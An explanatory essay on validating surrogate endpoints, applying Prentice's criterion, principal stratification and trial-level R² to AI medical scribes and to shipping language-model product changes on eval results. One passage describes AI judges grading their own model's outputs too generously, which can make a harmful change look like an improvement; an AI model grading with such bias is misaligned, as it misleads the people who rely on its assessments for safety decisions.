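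The 95% confidence interval for that half ran from 0.07 to 5.91, which Freedman and colleagues say is too wide to be informative. The formula divides by the drug's effect on T, which was only about two standard errors from zero, barely enough to distinguish it from chance. They recommend using the method only when the effect is at least four standard errors from zero. If a surrogate explained the drug's whole effect on T, investigators would have at most a 39% chance of showing that it explains at least half when the effect is two standard errors from zero, and at most a 92% chance when it is four. The invented scribe trial would need roughly 47,000 notes in each group to reach four standard errors.

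The method can also undervalue a good surrogate. Cholesterol varies within the same man, and one reading at one year cannot represent seven years of treatment. Adjusting for that reading would leave some of the treatment's effect unexplained even if cholesterol met the Prentice criterion. A scribe trial that used a crude record of note times would have the same problem.

Buyse and Molenberghs point out that investigators who already knew the effect on T that precisely would hardly need a surrogate. They also show that a surrogate can predict the outcome very well even when the proportion explained is almost unknown. In a trial of interferon for an eye disease, patients who had lost two lines on a sight chart by six months had about 19 times the odds of having lost three lines by one year. But the proportion explained was 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35.

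Values below 0 or above 1 are possible because the measure is not really a proportion. In the invented trial, the effect on T is 0.4 percentage points before adjusting for speed and 1.0 afterwards, which gives

proportion explained = 1 − 1.0 / 0.4 = −1.5

Minus 150% cannot be the share of the effect that speed explains. The formula gives a share only when the effect through the surrogate and the rest of the effect point the same way, and here they have opposite signs. A negative value is therefore a sign of a harm that the surrogate misses, though it is weak evidence when the interval is as wide as those above.

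The proportion of the treatment effect that a surrogate explains also depends on the scale used. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, the same data give 0.50 using log odds and 0.73 using the excess in the odds. Buyse and Molenberghs prefer to report the size of the effect on the true outcome (T) relative to the effect on the surrogate (S), along with the association between S and T among people on the same treatment. They recommend combining several trials because a single trial usually estimates the relative effect poorly.

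### What would rule out the paradox?

Chen and colleagues call a surrogate *consistent* if it avoids the paradox. They show that the existing criteria, including Prentice's, do not guarantee that a surrogate is consistent.

A surrogate with more than two levels can fail even when the Prentice criterion holds exactly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that errors appear in 1% of notes that take five minutes, 2% of those that take ten, and 20% of those that take thirty, with or without AI. Without AI, every note takes ten minutes. With AI, 90% take five minutes, and 10% take thirty because the clinician has to untangle a bad draft. The average time falls from 10 to 7.5 minutes, but the error rate rises from 2% to 2.9%, which an evaluation reporting only average time would not show.

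The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed in 2013 that the paradox needs at least one of three causes:

- The treatment affects T directly, against its effect through S. A scribe might save time but invent a medication.
- Something else affects both S and T, such as how complicated the visit was.
- The treatment improves S for people whose outcomes do not depend on it. A scribe might save time for clinicians who were never rushed, while the rushed ones gain nothing.

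To exclude all three, an investigator has to know a good deal about causes. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) instead proposes conditions that involve only observed data, so that investigators can test them. One simple set of such conditions follows from the averaging formula above. For a scribe, it would be enough that

1. for every time limit, at least as large a share of notes meets it with AI as without;
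2. among notes written without AI, quicker ones never have a higher error rate than slower ones;
3. among notes that took equally long, those written with AI never have a higher error rate.

If all of these conditions hold, the scribe cannot raise the overall error rate. Notes written with AI have an error rate no higher than that of equally quick notes written without it. Without AI, quicker notes have an error rate no higher than slower ones, so the shorter writing times with the scribe cannot raise the rate either.

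The scribe in the main example meets the conditions on time limits and quicker notes but fails the one that compares notes of equal length. Checking that condition requires counting errors in notes written with AI.

### When an easy visit explains both

Because the hospital assigned the AI scribe at random, the notes written with it are balanced overall against those written without it. Randomisation doesn't guarantee this balance when we compare only notes that took equally long, because the scribe affects how long a note takes.

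Suppose 500 visits are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and 500 are complicated, with an error rate of 3%. An AI scribe changes neither rate, so there are 20 errors with or without it. Without the scribe, clinicians finish the easy notes quickly and the complicated ones slowly, so quick notes have a 1% error rate. With the scribe, they also finish 200 of the complicated notes quickly, so there are now 700 quick notes with 11 errors, a rate of 1.6%. An analyst who compares quick notes with and without the scribe would conclude that it causes errors, although it has only moved some complicated visits into the quick group.

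The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the scribe records drug names better in those 200 notes, which reduces their error rate from 3% to 1%. Quick notes then have a 1% error rate and slow notes 3%, with or without AI. The Prentice criterion holds perfectly, even though speed has prevented no errors. If the developer released a version that was just as fast but worse at drug names, the hospital's surrogate would stop working.

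Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) give the general rule that adjusting for the observed value of an intermediate variable has no valid causal meaning unless that variable is as good as randomised. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* raises the same problem with Prentice's criteria, which ignore common causes of S and T. A scribe trial could record how complicated each visit was and compare visits of similar complexity, but this would account only for the common causes it recorded.

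### Comparing the same note with and without AI

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed *principal stratification* as a way round this problem. Gilbert and Hudgens explain and extend it in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*. Every note has two potential times, one with the AI scribe and one without, and analysts group notes by both times. Some notes would be quick either way, some slow either way, and some slow without the scribe but quick with it. The scribe can't move a note between groups, because each group is defined by both times. A comparison within a group is therefore a fair test of the scribe.

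Frangakis and Rubin call S a *principal surrogate* if the treatment has no effect on T in any group where it has no effect on S. Gilbert and Hudgens call this property causal necessity. They also require causal sufficiency, meaning that a large enough effect on S always comes with some effect on T.

Each clinician writes each note only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody sees both times. A note that was quick with AI might have been quick anyway. The two accounts of the main example below assume that the scribe never turns a quick note into a slow one. The arrows run from errors without AI to errors with it.

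| How the note would go | Notes | Errors, account A | Errors, account B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick either way | 400 | 4 → 8 | 4 → 4 |
| Slow alone, quick with AI | 300 | 9 → 6 | 6 → 10 |
| Slow either way | 300 | 9 → 12 | 12 → 12 |
| All notes | 1,000 | 22 → 26 | 22 → 26 |

Both accounts fit every number in the trial. In account A, the scribe prevents errors in the notes it speeds up and causes them in all the others, so the hospital should look for a fault in the drafts. In account B, the scribe causes errors only in the notes it speeds up, perhaps because clinicians sign them without checking, so the hospital should look at how they review notes. Collecting more notes of the same kind would not show which account is right.

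Speed is a principal surrogate in account B but not in account A, because in A the scribe also adds errors to notes whose speed it leaves unchanged. Yet the surrogate paradox occurs in both. Causal necessity and sufficiency, as Gilbert and Hudgens define them for the general case, require errors to change where speed changes, but not necessarily to fall. For trials that test for a benefit, Gilbert and Hudgens suggest a one-sided version of sufficiency, which account B would fail.

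Analysts have to add assumptions to choose between such accounts. The choice is easier in the HIV vaccine trials that Gilbert and Hudgens studied, because people on placebo have almost no immune response to HIV, so one of the two potential values is known for everybody. Analysts use a measurement from before the trial to predict the immune response that a person on placebo would have had to the vaccine. They must assume that this measurement gives no further information about the risk of infection once they know the response to the vaccine.

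A scribe trial lacks this advantage because note times without AI vary a great deal. Analysts could predict them from each clinician's usual speed before the trial. By analogy, they would then have to assume that, among notes with the same potential times (with and without AI), habitually fast clinicians make as many errors as habitually slow ones. That is hard to believe, because experience probably affects both speed and accuracy. Researchers could better estimate both times by asking similar clinicians to document the same recorded, simulated visit with and without the scribe, though clinicians may check more carefully when they know they are in an experiment.

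### What a trial of an AI assistant would have to record

All these methods need S and T measured for the same unit, whether a note, a visit or a patient. AI trials often record time per clinician and harm per patient, if they record harm at all. In the Hawaiian pilot, the headline time was an average across clinicians, while the accuracy ratings concerned individual notes. An analyst can use averages to check whether faster clinicians make fewer errors, but not whether a given clinician makes more errors in the notes he hurries, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know. Linking time to harm is even harder when the harm occurs months later, at another hospital with its own records.

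A trial that never measures T can check only that the treatment affects the surrogate, which is one of the four conditions in the first table. Old records might also show that quick notes tend to have fewer errors. The analyst who forecast an error rate of 1.6% had only these two facts, but the scribe raised errors. Checking for errors only in the notes written with AI is not enough either, because the Prentice criterion compares those notes with notes written without AI.

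Investigators can choose a better surrogate than total minutes. Prentice allows a surrogate to combine several measurements, and suggests that a cancer trial might record both the diagnosis and whether any disease remained after treatment. A scribe trial could record the minutes a clinician spends writing, the minutes she spends checking the draft, and the number of corrections she makes. If skipped checks cause the extra errors, error rates with and without AI should be closer among notes with equal checking than among notes with equal total times.

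Manyara and colleagues judge Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Part of the reason is that investigators who have measured the true outcome, T, well enough to test the criteria already know whether the assistant they tested adds errors. They would need the surrogate only for the next assistant, and a single trial gives little reason to think the relationship between the surrogate and T will hold there too.

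## Do gains on a surrogate predict gains in safety across many trials?

A hospital that has counted the errors made with one AI scribe may want to judge the next by speed alone. It first needs results from randomised trials of many scribes, with both speed and errors measured in each. If the scribes that save the most time also prevent the most errors, the time a new scribe saves is evidence about its errors. Statisticians call this relationship *trial-level surrogacy*.

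*Meta-Analysis for the Evaluation of Potential Surrogate Markers* (Daniels and Hughes, 1997) and *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) showed how to combine drug trials to test whether a treatment's effect on a surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome of interest. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as the best-known way to validate a surrogate for regulators.

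### One pair of effects from each trial

Let *a* be a trial's effect on the surrogate and *b* its effect on the true outcome. Each trial supplies one pair, which is one point on a graph. The trial-level R² is the squared correlation between *a* and *b* across these points:

trial-level R² = Cov(a, b)² / (Var(a) × Var(b))

Var measures how much each effect varies from trial to trial, and Cov measures how much the two effects vary together. If R² is 1, the points lie on a straight line. If it is 0.6, differences in *a* account for 60% of the variation in *b*.

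Buyse and Molenberghs's team also calculate an individual-level R², the squared correlation between S and T among people in the same trial on the same treatment. A doctor can use it to tell a patient what her test result means for her future. But a regulator who wants to know what a new drug will do needs the trial-level R². Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues (2004), in *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm*, point out that a finding at the individual level implies nothing about the trial level.

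The 2000 paper applied the method to four trials of chemotherapy in 1,194 women with advanced ovarian cancer, using the time until the cancer progressed as the surrogate and survival as the true outcome. Four data points were too few, so the analysts treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave them 50. The R² was 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the individual level. The analysts concluded that time to progression could stand in for survival in this disease, but that using it would save only a modest amount of time because most patients died within a year of progression.

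Even when R² is high, a prediction for a single trial can be too imprecise to be useful. In one of the smaller trials, with 274 patients, adding a third drug lengthened the time to progression by about 28%. The model used the two larger trials to predict that survival would be about 19% longer, close to the 15% found in the smaller trial. But the standard error was large enough that the prediction was compatible with anything from 8% shorter survival to 53% longer, so the surrogate result alone could not show whether the third drug extended life.

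### The surrogate threshold effect

Because a given R² is hard to interpret when making a decision, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, propose reporting the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true outcome. An analyst finds it by fitting a line through the points and drawing a band around the line in which the next trial's effect on the true outcome should fall 95% of the time. The threshold is the smallest effect on the surrogate at which the whole band lies on the side of benefit.

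Colon cancer recurrence, which DeMets and colleagues accept as a surrogate in trials of fluorouracil, predicts effects on survival well across trials. Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, analysed ten trials with a total of 10,255 patients with early-stage cancer. The surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. They measured effects as hazard ratios, which compare the rates of events in two groups, so a ratio of 0.90 means a 10% lower rate. Effects on disease-free survival and on overall survival had a correlation of 0.94 (an R² of about 0.88).

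The surrogate threshold effect was a hazard ratio of 0.93. A new treatment would have to reduce the rate of recurrence or death by at least 7% before anyone could predict that it prolongs life. To allow for chance in the new trial, the whole confidence interval should lie below 0.93.

Some of this agreement arises because a death counts as an event in both measures. A study of AI scribes that compared minutes saved with patients injured would not get this automatic agreement, because those two measures have no events in common.

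PSA, a protein made by prostate cells and measured with a blood test, is a much worse surrogate. Doctors take a fall in PSA as a sign that prostate cancer treatment is working. In *Validation of Biomarkers as Surrogates for Clinical Endpoints*, Buyse, Vangeneugden and colleagues studied PSA in two trials of the drug liarozole in men with advanced disease. Men whose PSA had responded had 5.5 times higher odds of surviving beyond any given time than the others. But when the researchers divided the patients by trial and country into 19 groups, the trial-level R² was only 0.05. Using every PSA reading over time instead of a single response raised it to 0.45, which they still considered too low.

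One possible explanation is that men with a better prognosis are more likely both to respond and to live long, whatever drug they take. The estimate is also imprecise, because some groups had as few as four patients and the drug hardly changed survival overall. Even so, the example is a reason not to conclude that a scribe prevents errors just because quick clinicians make few.

### How few trials can mislead

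*Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a re-analysis of lung cancer data, classifies an R² above 0.9 as excellent, above 0.75 as very good, above 0.5 as good, above 0.25 as moderate, and anything lower as poor. With little data, the confidence interval for R² can span most of this scale. In *Recurrence-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival*, a study of oesophageal cancer, the adjusted R² across institutions was 100%, with a confidence interval from 40% to 100%.

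A single trial can also make the relationship look much stronger. The 2008 colorectal analysis included ten trials in advanced disease, where effects on progression-free survival and overall survival had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation fell to 0.74 without one trial of 150 patients, in which the treatment had done extremely well on both measures. The threshold moved from a hazard ratio of 0.86 to 0.77, so a new drug would need a much larger effect on the surrogate. The analysts found no fault in the trial that would justify excluding it.

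Individual trials can also obscure a relationship. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) compares vaccines' effects on antibodies with their effects on infection. Without the trials run by the manufacturer Sanofi, the data would suggest a strong relationship, but there are too few independent trials to establish whether one exists.

Researchers sometimes declare a surrogate valid without such evidence. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, a literature review, found 47 studies that concluded progression-free survival was a valid surrogate. Only 24 reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 gave no quantitative argument.

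### Treating each change to an AI product as a trial

A software company may test hundreds of changes to the same product, whereas drug companies run few trials of any one kind of treatment. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, by Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify, uses this larger number of tests to apply trial-level surrogacy to products built on language models. It treats each change, such as a new prompt or a different model, as a trial.

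His surrogate is the change's effect on results in an offline evaluation, or eval, in which the developer runs the old and new versions on a set of tasks and grades the answers. The true outcome is the change's effect on live users. Developers usually measure this with an A/B test, a randomised experiment that gives some users the old version and others the new one. The question is when a good eval result justifies releasing a change without an A/B test.

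His main example is an assistant that answers customer support requests. The eval grades whether each reply resolves the request correctly under company policy. The live outcome is whether the problem stays resolved, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact from the customer within seven days.

Developers usually validate an eval by checking that its grades match those of human graders, or that it ranks models as people do. Schultzberg argues that neither check shows whether a change should be released, because changes that raise the score might do nothing for customers even if the eval grades every reply correctly.

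The Prentice criterion doesn't answer this question either. Developers can't test the criterion here, because the eval grades replies to test tasks while the live outcome concerns customers, so no unit has both measurements. Even if they could test it, the result would not show whether gains on the eval predict gains in the live outcome across changes, because Schultzberg proves that either kind of validity can hold without the other. Invented trials of AI scribes can illustrate his two constructions.

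In the first, every scribe saves either one or two minutes per note and affects errors only through speed, so the Prentice criterion holds in every trial. But quicker notes contain fewer errors at half of the hospitals and more at the other half. If the size of the effect on errors is the same everywhere, knowing that a new scribe saves two minutes instead of one does not help predict whether errors will rise or fall.

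In the second case, better drafts both save time and prevent errors, and the two effects are exactly proportional across scribes, so the time a scribe saves perfectly predicts its effect on errors. Within each trial, though, the time spent on a note is only a rough sign of how good its draft was. Among notes that took equally long, those written with the scribe still have fewer errors, so the Prentice criterion fails in every trial.

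### Noise makes a good surrogate look weak

A company's records contain estimates of effects, which differ from the true effects by chance. This noise makes the points on the graph scatter more widely and lowers the observed R². Schultzberg shows that each measurement shrinks it by a factor called its reliability:

reliability = variance of the true effects / (variance of the true effects + variance of the noise)

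In the customer-support example, true effects on the eval have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, so the reliability is 4 / 5 = 0.8. True effects on the live outcome have a variance of 0.09, and so does the noise, so the reliability is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, an analyst who ignores the noise will find

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and may discard a useful eval.

The remedy is to subtract the noise, whose size is known from the standard errors, before calculating R². Schultzberg tested this on simulated records of 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5, where the noise varied as much as the true effects. The correction raised the average estimate from about 0.13 to 0.53, though a typical corrected estimate was still off by 0.17.

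The correction assumes that the chance errors in the two estimates are unrelated. This is plausible when the eval uses test tasks and the A/B test uses live customers, but a scribe trial would probably measure time and mistakes in the same notes. If one group happened to get more of the complicated visits, its notes would take longer and contain more mistakes, which would make the effects on time and mistakes look related. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between the chance errors makes a true R² of 0.6 appear as 0.98. To address this, investigators could measure time and mistakes in separate samples of notes, or model both measurements for each note together, as the ovarian cancer analysis did for each patient.

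Incomplete records can also make a surrogate look more predictive than it is. If a company ran A/B tests only on changes that had already done well on the eval, the correction may subtract more noise than the remaining data contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the estimated R² is then 1 when the true value is 0.6. Something similar could happen if hospitals ran full trials only of scribes that had saved time in a pilot.

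### When to release, test or drop a change

Once developers know how the two effects are related, they can use the eval result to forecast the effect on users. Schultzberg's rule is to "ship" a change without an A/B test if its chance of helping users is high enough, such as 90% or more, "kill" it if the chance is low enough, such as 10% or less, and A/B test everything in between.

In his example, the average change raises the eval score by 0.5 percentage points and the share of problems resolved by 0.05 points. With a true R² of 0.6 and a standard error of 1 point on the eval, a change that gains *x* points on the eval has

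expected effect on users = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

Actual effects vary around this forecast with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. For a gain of 2.94 points, the forecast is 0.277, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero. If the effects follow a normal distribution, there is a 10% chance that the true effect is zero or negative, so 2.94 points is the surrogate threshold effect. The company releases changes with gains above this threshold without an A/B test, drops changes below −3.02 points and tests the rest. Under this rule, it would release about 14% of changes, drop 6% and test 80%.

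The threshold depends on how good the evidence is. It falls to 2.36 points if the company halves the noise in the eval, and to 1.85 if R² is 0.9. If R² is 0.3, it rises to 4.84, and the company releases fewer than 3% of changes without a test.

These figures assume that the company knows the true relationship, but in practice the company has to estimate it. In simulations with a 5% limit and records of 100 past changes, about one company in five would end up with a rule that exceeds the limit. With 400 past changes, about one in 17 would. More data does not help if the normal distribution describes the data poorly. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes followed a different, weaker relationship. The estimate of R² was nearly right, but 26% of released changes failed to help users, when the limit was 10%.

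### When an AI judge marks the two versions differently

Many developers use a language model to grade the answers, because people are slow and expensive. Such a judge makes mistakes. If it makes them equally often on both versions, all the effects shrink by the same proportion and R² stays the same. The problem is worse if the judge grades one version more harshly.

In Schultzberg's example, a judge passes 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because of their style. It also passes 5% of bad replies from either version. The new version is better, with 65% good replies compared with the old version's 63%.

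| Per 10,000 replies | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 6,300 | 6,500 |
| Good replies that the judge passes | 5,670 (90%) | 5,655 (87%) |
| Bad replies | 3,700 | 3,500 |
| Bad replies that the judge passes | 185 (5%) | 175 (5%) |
| All replies that the judge passes | 5,855 | 5,830 |

A real gain of 2.0 percentage points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Grading more replies would only make the company more confident of the wrong answer. If the company knew only that the judge's accuracy differed by up to three points between versions, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

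The judge may also err in the other direction and be too generous to a new version built on the same model as itself, because language models are known to favour text they wrote themselves. This error is more dangerous for safety, since it could make a harmful change look like an improvement. To detect it, people need to measure the judge's accuracy on each version by grading a sample of answers from both, because checking the judge only on the old version would miss the problem.

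Human reviewers can have the same fault. If clinicians spot their own mistakes more easily than an AI scribe's fluent fabrications, an error count will make the scribe look more accurate than it is.

### Unlike changes can manufacture a relationship

Combining every kind of change to get more data can badly mislead an analyst. Schultzberg constructs an example with two classes of changes, one with poor average effects on both the eval and the live outcome, and the other with good average effects on both. Within each class, the two effects are unrelated, so R² is 0. But when both classes are plotted on a single graph, the two clouds of points lie along a diagonal, and the pooled R² is 0.81.

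In a more realistic simulation, one class resembles small changes to prompts and has an R² of 0.72, while the other resembles swaps of the underlying model and has an R² of 0.02. Pooling them gives an R² of 0.27, which is inaccurate for both classes. A company that applied the pooled rule to model swaps with a 5% limit would release about 10% of them untested, and 10.6% of those would fail to help users. A rule estimated from model swaps alone would set the threshold at 13.5 points and send every swap to an A/B test.

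Medical statisticians, by contrast, often want variety. The 2000 paper argues that differences in patients and treatments increase confidence in a surrogate, provided the relationship stays much the same across settings. The colorectal analysis recommends including several treatments that work to different degrees. Variety is misleading, however, when the relationship appears only after different kinds of trial are combined. Schultzberg therefore suggests estimating the slope separately for each class and testing whether the slopes agree. With a handful of trials in each class, such a test would often miss a real difference.

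Pooling trials of scribes, coding assistants and chatbots could easily produce a misleading correlation between time saved and safety. Mature products might both save more time and do less harm than crude ones, so the two would be strongly related across products even if a faster version of any particular scribe were no safer than the version before it.

### Releasing on the surrogate hides its failure

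Before a company adopts the rule, it sees every change's effect on both the eval and users. Afterwards, it sees the effect on users only for changes it still A/B tests. In the customer-support example, those are the changes between −3.02 and 2.94 points on the eval. If large gains on the eval stop helping customers, the harm comes from changes above 2.94 points, which the company no longer A/B tests.

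A surrogate could stop predicting benefits to users if developers learn to raise the score without improving the product. Schultzberg simulates a company that considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, any true eval gain beyond two points hurts users. The company still releases about 19 changes per period without an A/B test, and 31% of them fail to help users, compared with a limit of 10%. Statistical monitoring of the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

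The solution is to keep running A/B tests on a random share of the changes that the rule would release. When the simulated company tests 40% of them, it detects the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the problem begins. The share has to be random because developers might otherwise test only the changes they already doubt.

A hospital that validated time saved against errors once and then stopped counting errors would lose evidence in the same way.

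### A test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on public data from Upworthy, a website that ran randomised tests of different headlines for the same article. He used one comparison from each of 183 tests. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each headline conveyed what the reader would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked.

Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. To keep the risk at 10%, a headline would have had to gain 134 points on a scale with a maximum of 100, so the rule required an A/B test for all 183 changes before release.

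This is weak evidence about evals in general. A clear headline doesn't necessarily attract clicks, and Schultzberg chose the mismatch partly to show that precise measurement does not make a surrogate valid. A judge that rated how tempting the headlines were might have predicted clicks better. He also pooled ten classes of headline changes, and the 9 to 27 comparisons in each were too few to rule out a useful relationship within a class. But the example does show a strength of the rule, since people who follow it keep testing when they lack evidence for the surrogate.

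Time spent in notes has the same weakness as these ratings. Software can log it to the second for every clinician, but that precision is not evidence that it predicts harm.

### Putting harm in place of the live outcome

Schultzberg's examples of live outcomes are engagement, revenue and the share of problems resolved. In an argument about safety, these are also surrogates, though they may be what a company wants to know. Customers might spend longer with a chatbot because it encourages a delusion. A customer who gets wrong advice about a medicine and believes it has no reason to contact the company again within seven days, so the problem counts as resolved.

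One might hope to connect the eval to harm in two steps, by showing that it predicts engagement and that engagement predicts harm. This works only if both relationships are very strong. Let r₁ be the correlation between effects on the eval and on engagement, and r₂ the correlation between effects on engagement and on harm. The correlation between effects on the eval and on harm can then lie anywhere in the range

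r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If both R² values are 0.5, the borderline of "good" on the lung cancer scale, and both correlations are positive, the correlation between effects on the eval and effects on harm could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Effects on the eval could predict effects on harm perfectly or not at all, so researchers have to measure the effects on harm directly.

The acceptable risk also depends on the outcome. The rule limits the chance that a change fails to help, but doesn't account for how bad the failure would be. A 10% chance of resolving slightly fewer complaints may be tolerable, but few hospitals would accept a 10% chance of injuring more patients. With a limit of 1%, Schultzberg's formula puts the threshold in the customer-support example at 5.38 points, and the company could release only about 1.5% of its changes without a test. A stricter limit reduces the amount of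 testing a surrogate saves, even when the surrogate is fairly good.

### What a collection of paired effects would need

To validate time saved as a surrogate for harm, researchers would need a set of randomised comparisons of AI assistants that each measure effects on time and on a named harm. The comparisons should all test one kind of change, such as updates to scribes in general practice, and the researchers should define that kind before looking at the results. Some of the changes should save a lot of time and others little or none, because a line fitted to nearly identical points can't reliably show how harm changes with time saved. The set must also include the failures, and whoever counts the harms must be able to find them equally well in the groups with and without AI.

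There is no fixed minimum number of trials. The colorectal analysis used ten in each stage of the disease, and its results were fragile, as described above. Schultzberg's main example assumes 200 past changes. In simulations for the 2000 paper, with little variation between trials, the statistical software reached a solution in 98% of attempts with 50 trials but in only 44% with ten.

A large trial could supply several pairs if analysts treated each hospital as a separate unit, as they did for ovarian cancer. But this would test only one product, so it would not show whether the relationship holds for others.

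Rare harms make the task much harder. Suppose one visit in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, and the true effects of different scribes vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 injuries per 1,000 visits. A trial with 10,000 visits in each group would estimate its scribe's effect with a standard error of about 0.45 injuries per 1,000 visits. The reliability would be 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.20), or about 0.17. Even if time were measured perfectly, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.10. To reach the reliability of 0.5 in Schultzberg's example, every trial would need about 50,000 visits per group.

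Starting with errors that somebody acted on would be more practical because they are more common than injuries. But linking those errors to injuries would bring back the uncertainty of a two-step argument.

The evaluations in Hawaii and London estimate an effect on time, but their headline results include no effect on harm to compare it with. Schultzberg cites a 2026 paper by Aman Gupta and colleagues that compares AI-judged eval results with live outcomes across versions of a customer-support assistant. This question needs that kind of comparison, but the paper's outcomes are measures of business performance rather than safety.

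Lack of access to data may be as great an obstacle as sample size. The PSA study argues that a serious search for valid surrogates requires companies to share their patient-level trial data once a drug is approved. With AI assistants, the developer often has records of each version's performance, while hospitals and insurers know which patients were harmed. Unless they link those records, nobody can pair each trial's change in the surrogate with its change in safety.

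## What do studies of AI scribes show about speed, and what about safety?

Trials of AI scribes do not yet provide the paired estimates of effects on time and harm needed to validate time saved as a surrogate for safety. Investigators have measured time carefully but have mostly relied on clinicians to report errors. Other researchers have audited the notes, usually without measuring clinicians' time.

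### How much time scribes save

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at UCLA Health. The trial assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or usual practice for two months from November 2024. The primary outcome was the time spent writing each note. Relative to the control group, it fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX, a reduction that chance could easily produce. The confidence intervals for the two scribes overlap, so the trial does not establish that Nabla saves more time than DAX.

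UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49, a saving of 41 seconds. The control physicians also got 18 seconds faster, so the randomised comparison attributes only about 23 seconds of the saving to Nabla. A before-and-after study with no control group would have attributed all 41 seconds to it.

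Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits and DAX in 33.5%, and the group averages presumably include notes from the other visits. If Nabla saved time only where physicians used it, the average saving of 23 seconds per note works out to about 78 seconds per scribed note. Averaging over all visits could also hide harm. If Nabla doubled the rate of some error in the visits where physicians used it, the rate across the group would rise by only about 30%.

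To assess safety, the investigators asked physicians how often they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies. The average answers on a five-point scale were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, or roughly "occasionally". Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common faults. Physicians reported one mild adverse event. These results are somewhat reassuring, but physicians can report only the inaccuracies they notice, and questions about a scribe don't measure how often errors occur in notes that physicians write alone. A two-month trial is also far too small to detect a rare serious injury.

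A second randomised trial took place at the University of Wisconsin. Afshar and Baumann (2026) state in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the university's hospitals and the National Institutes of Health funded the trial and that the scribe's developer did not. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website about trials in routine care, 66 clinicians took part over 24 weeks in a stepped-wedge design. In this design, everyone eventually gets the intervention, but at randomly assigned times, and those still waiting serve as controls.

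Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day. Clinicians were less exhausted, and their professional fulfilment rose slightly, but not significantly. Note quality did not fall, and the diagnostic codes used for billing became more accurate. The trial's stated aim was to improve clinicians' well-being, and exhaustion is close to a direct measure of that. Billing-code accuracy is a process measure, and a clinician can code a visit correctly but still write the wrong prescription.

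Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes the largest comparison, a non-randomised study of more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted scribes and 6,770 colleagues who did not, at five American hospital systems. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation (10%) and 13 fewer minutes in the record system overall (3%). Their time in the system outside working hours did not differ significantly from their colleagues'. Clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits cut their documentation time by three times as much, but only 32% of adopters used one that often.

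Adopters also saw half a patient more per week. If a visit takes 20 minutes, that accounts for 10 of the roughly 80 minutes saved in a five-day week. Nobody knows how they used the other 70 minutes, and the argument that scribes make clinicians less tired, and so more careful, depends on how they did.

Large totals can make these savings look bigger than they are. Harvey and colleagues cite a finding from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, that scribes saved 15,700 hours of documentation in a year. Ekstrom puts the number of visits at about 2.5 million, which means scribes saved about 23 seconds per visit. She also cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload (0.71 standard deviations), but the studies differed widely and their methods were generally poor.

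### Clinicians feel a larger saving than the logs record

In the Hawaiian pilot, the heavier users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, according to the record system's logs. Their evening and weekend work fell by 3.6 minutes a day, or 18 minutes in a five-day week, a change that was not statistically significant. The survey answers suggested a much larger drop in work outside clinic. Before the pilot, 25 of the 79 clinicians said they spent at least eight hours a week in the record system outside clinic, and afterwards six did. The number who reported three hours or less rose from 36 to 62.

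Harvey and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have misjudged their time, and note that the survey covered everyone while the logs covered only the 45 heavier users. That difference makes the gap between the survey and the logs harder to explain, since the heavier users should have saved the most time. They also suggest that the scribe reduces mental effort. Clinicians' ratings of how mentally demanding their notes were fell from 12.3 to 6.6 on a scale from 0 to 20, and someone who finishes the day less drained may well remember a shorter evening. Under either explanation, self-reported time is a poor substitute for logged time, so an evaluation that relies on it uses a surrogate for the efficiency metric itself.

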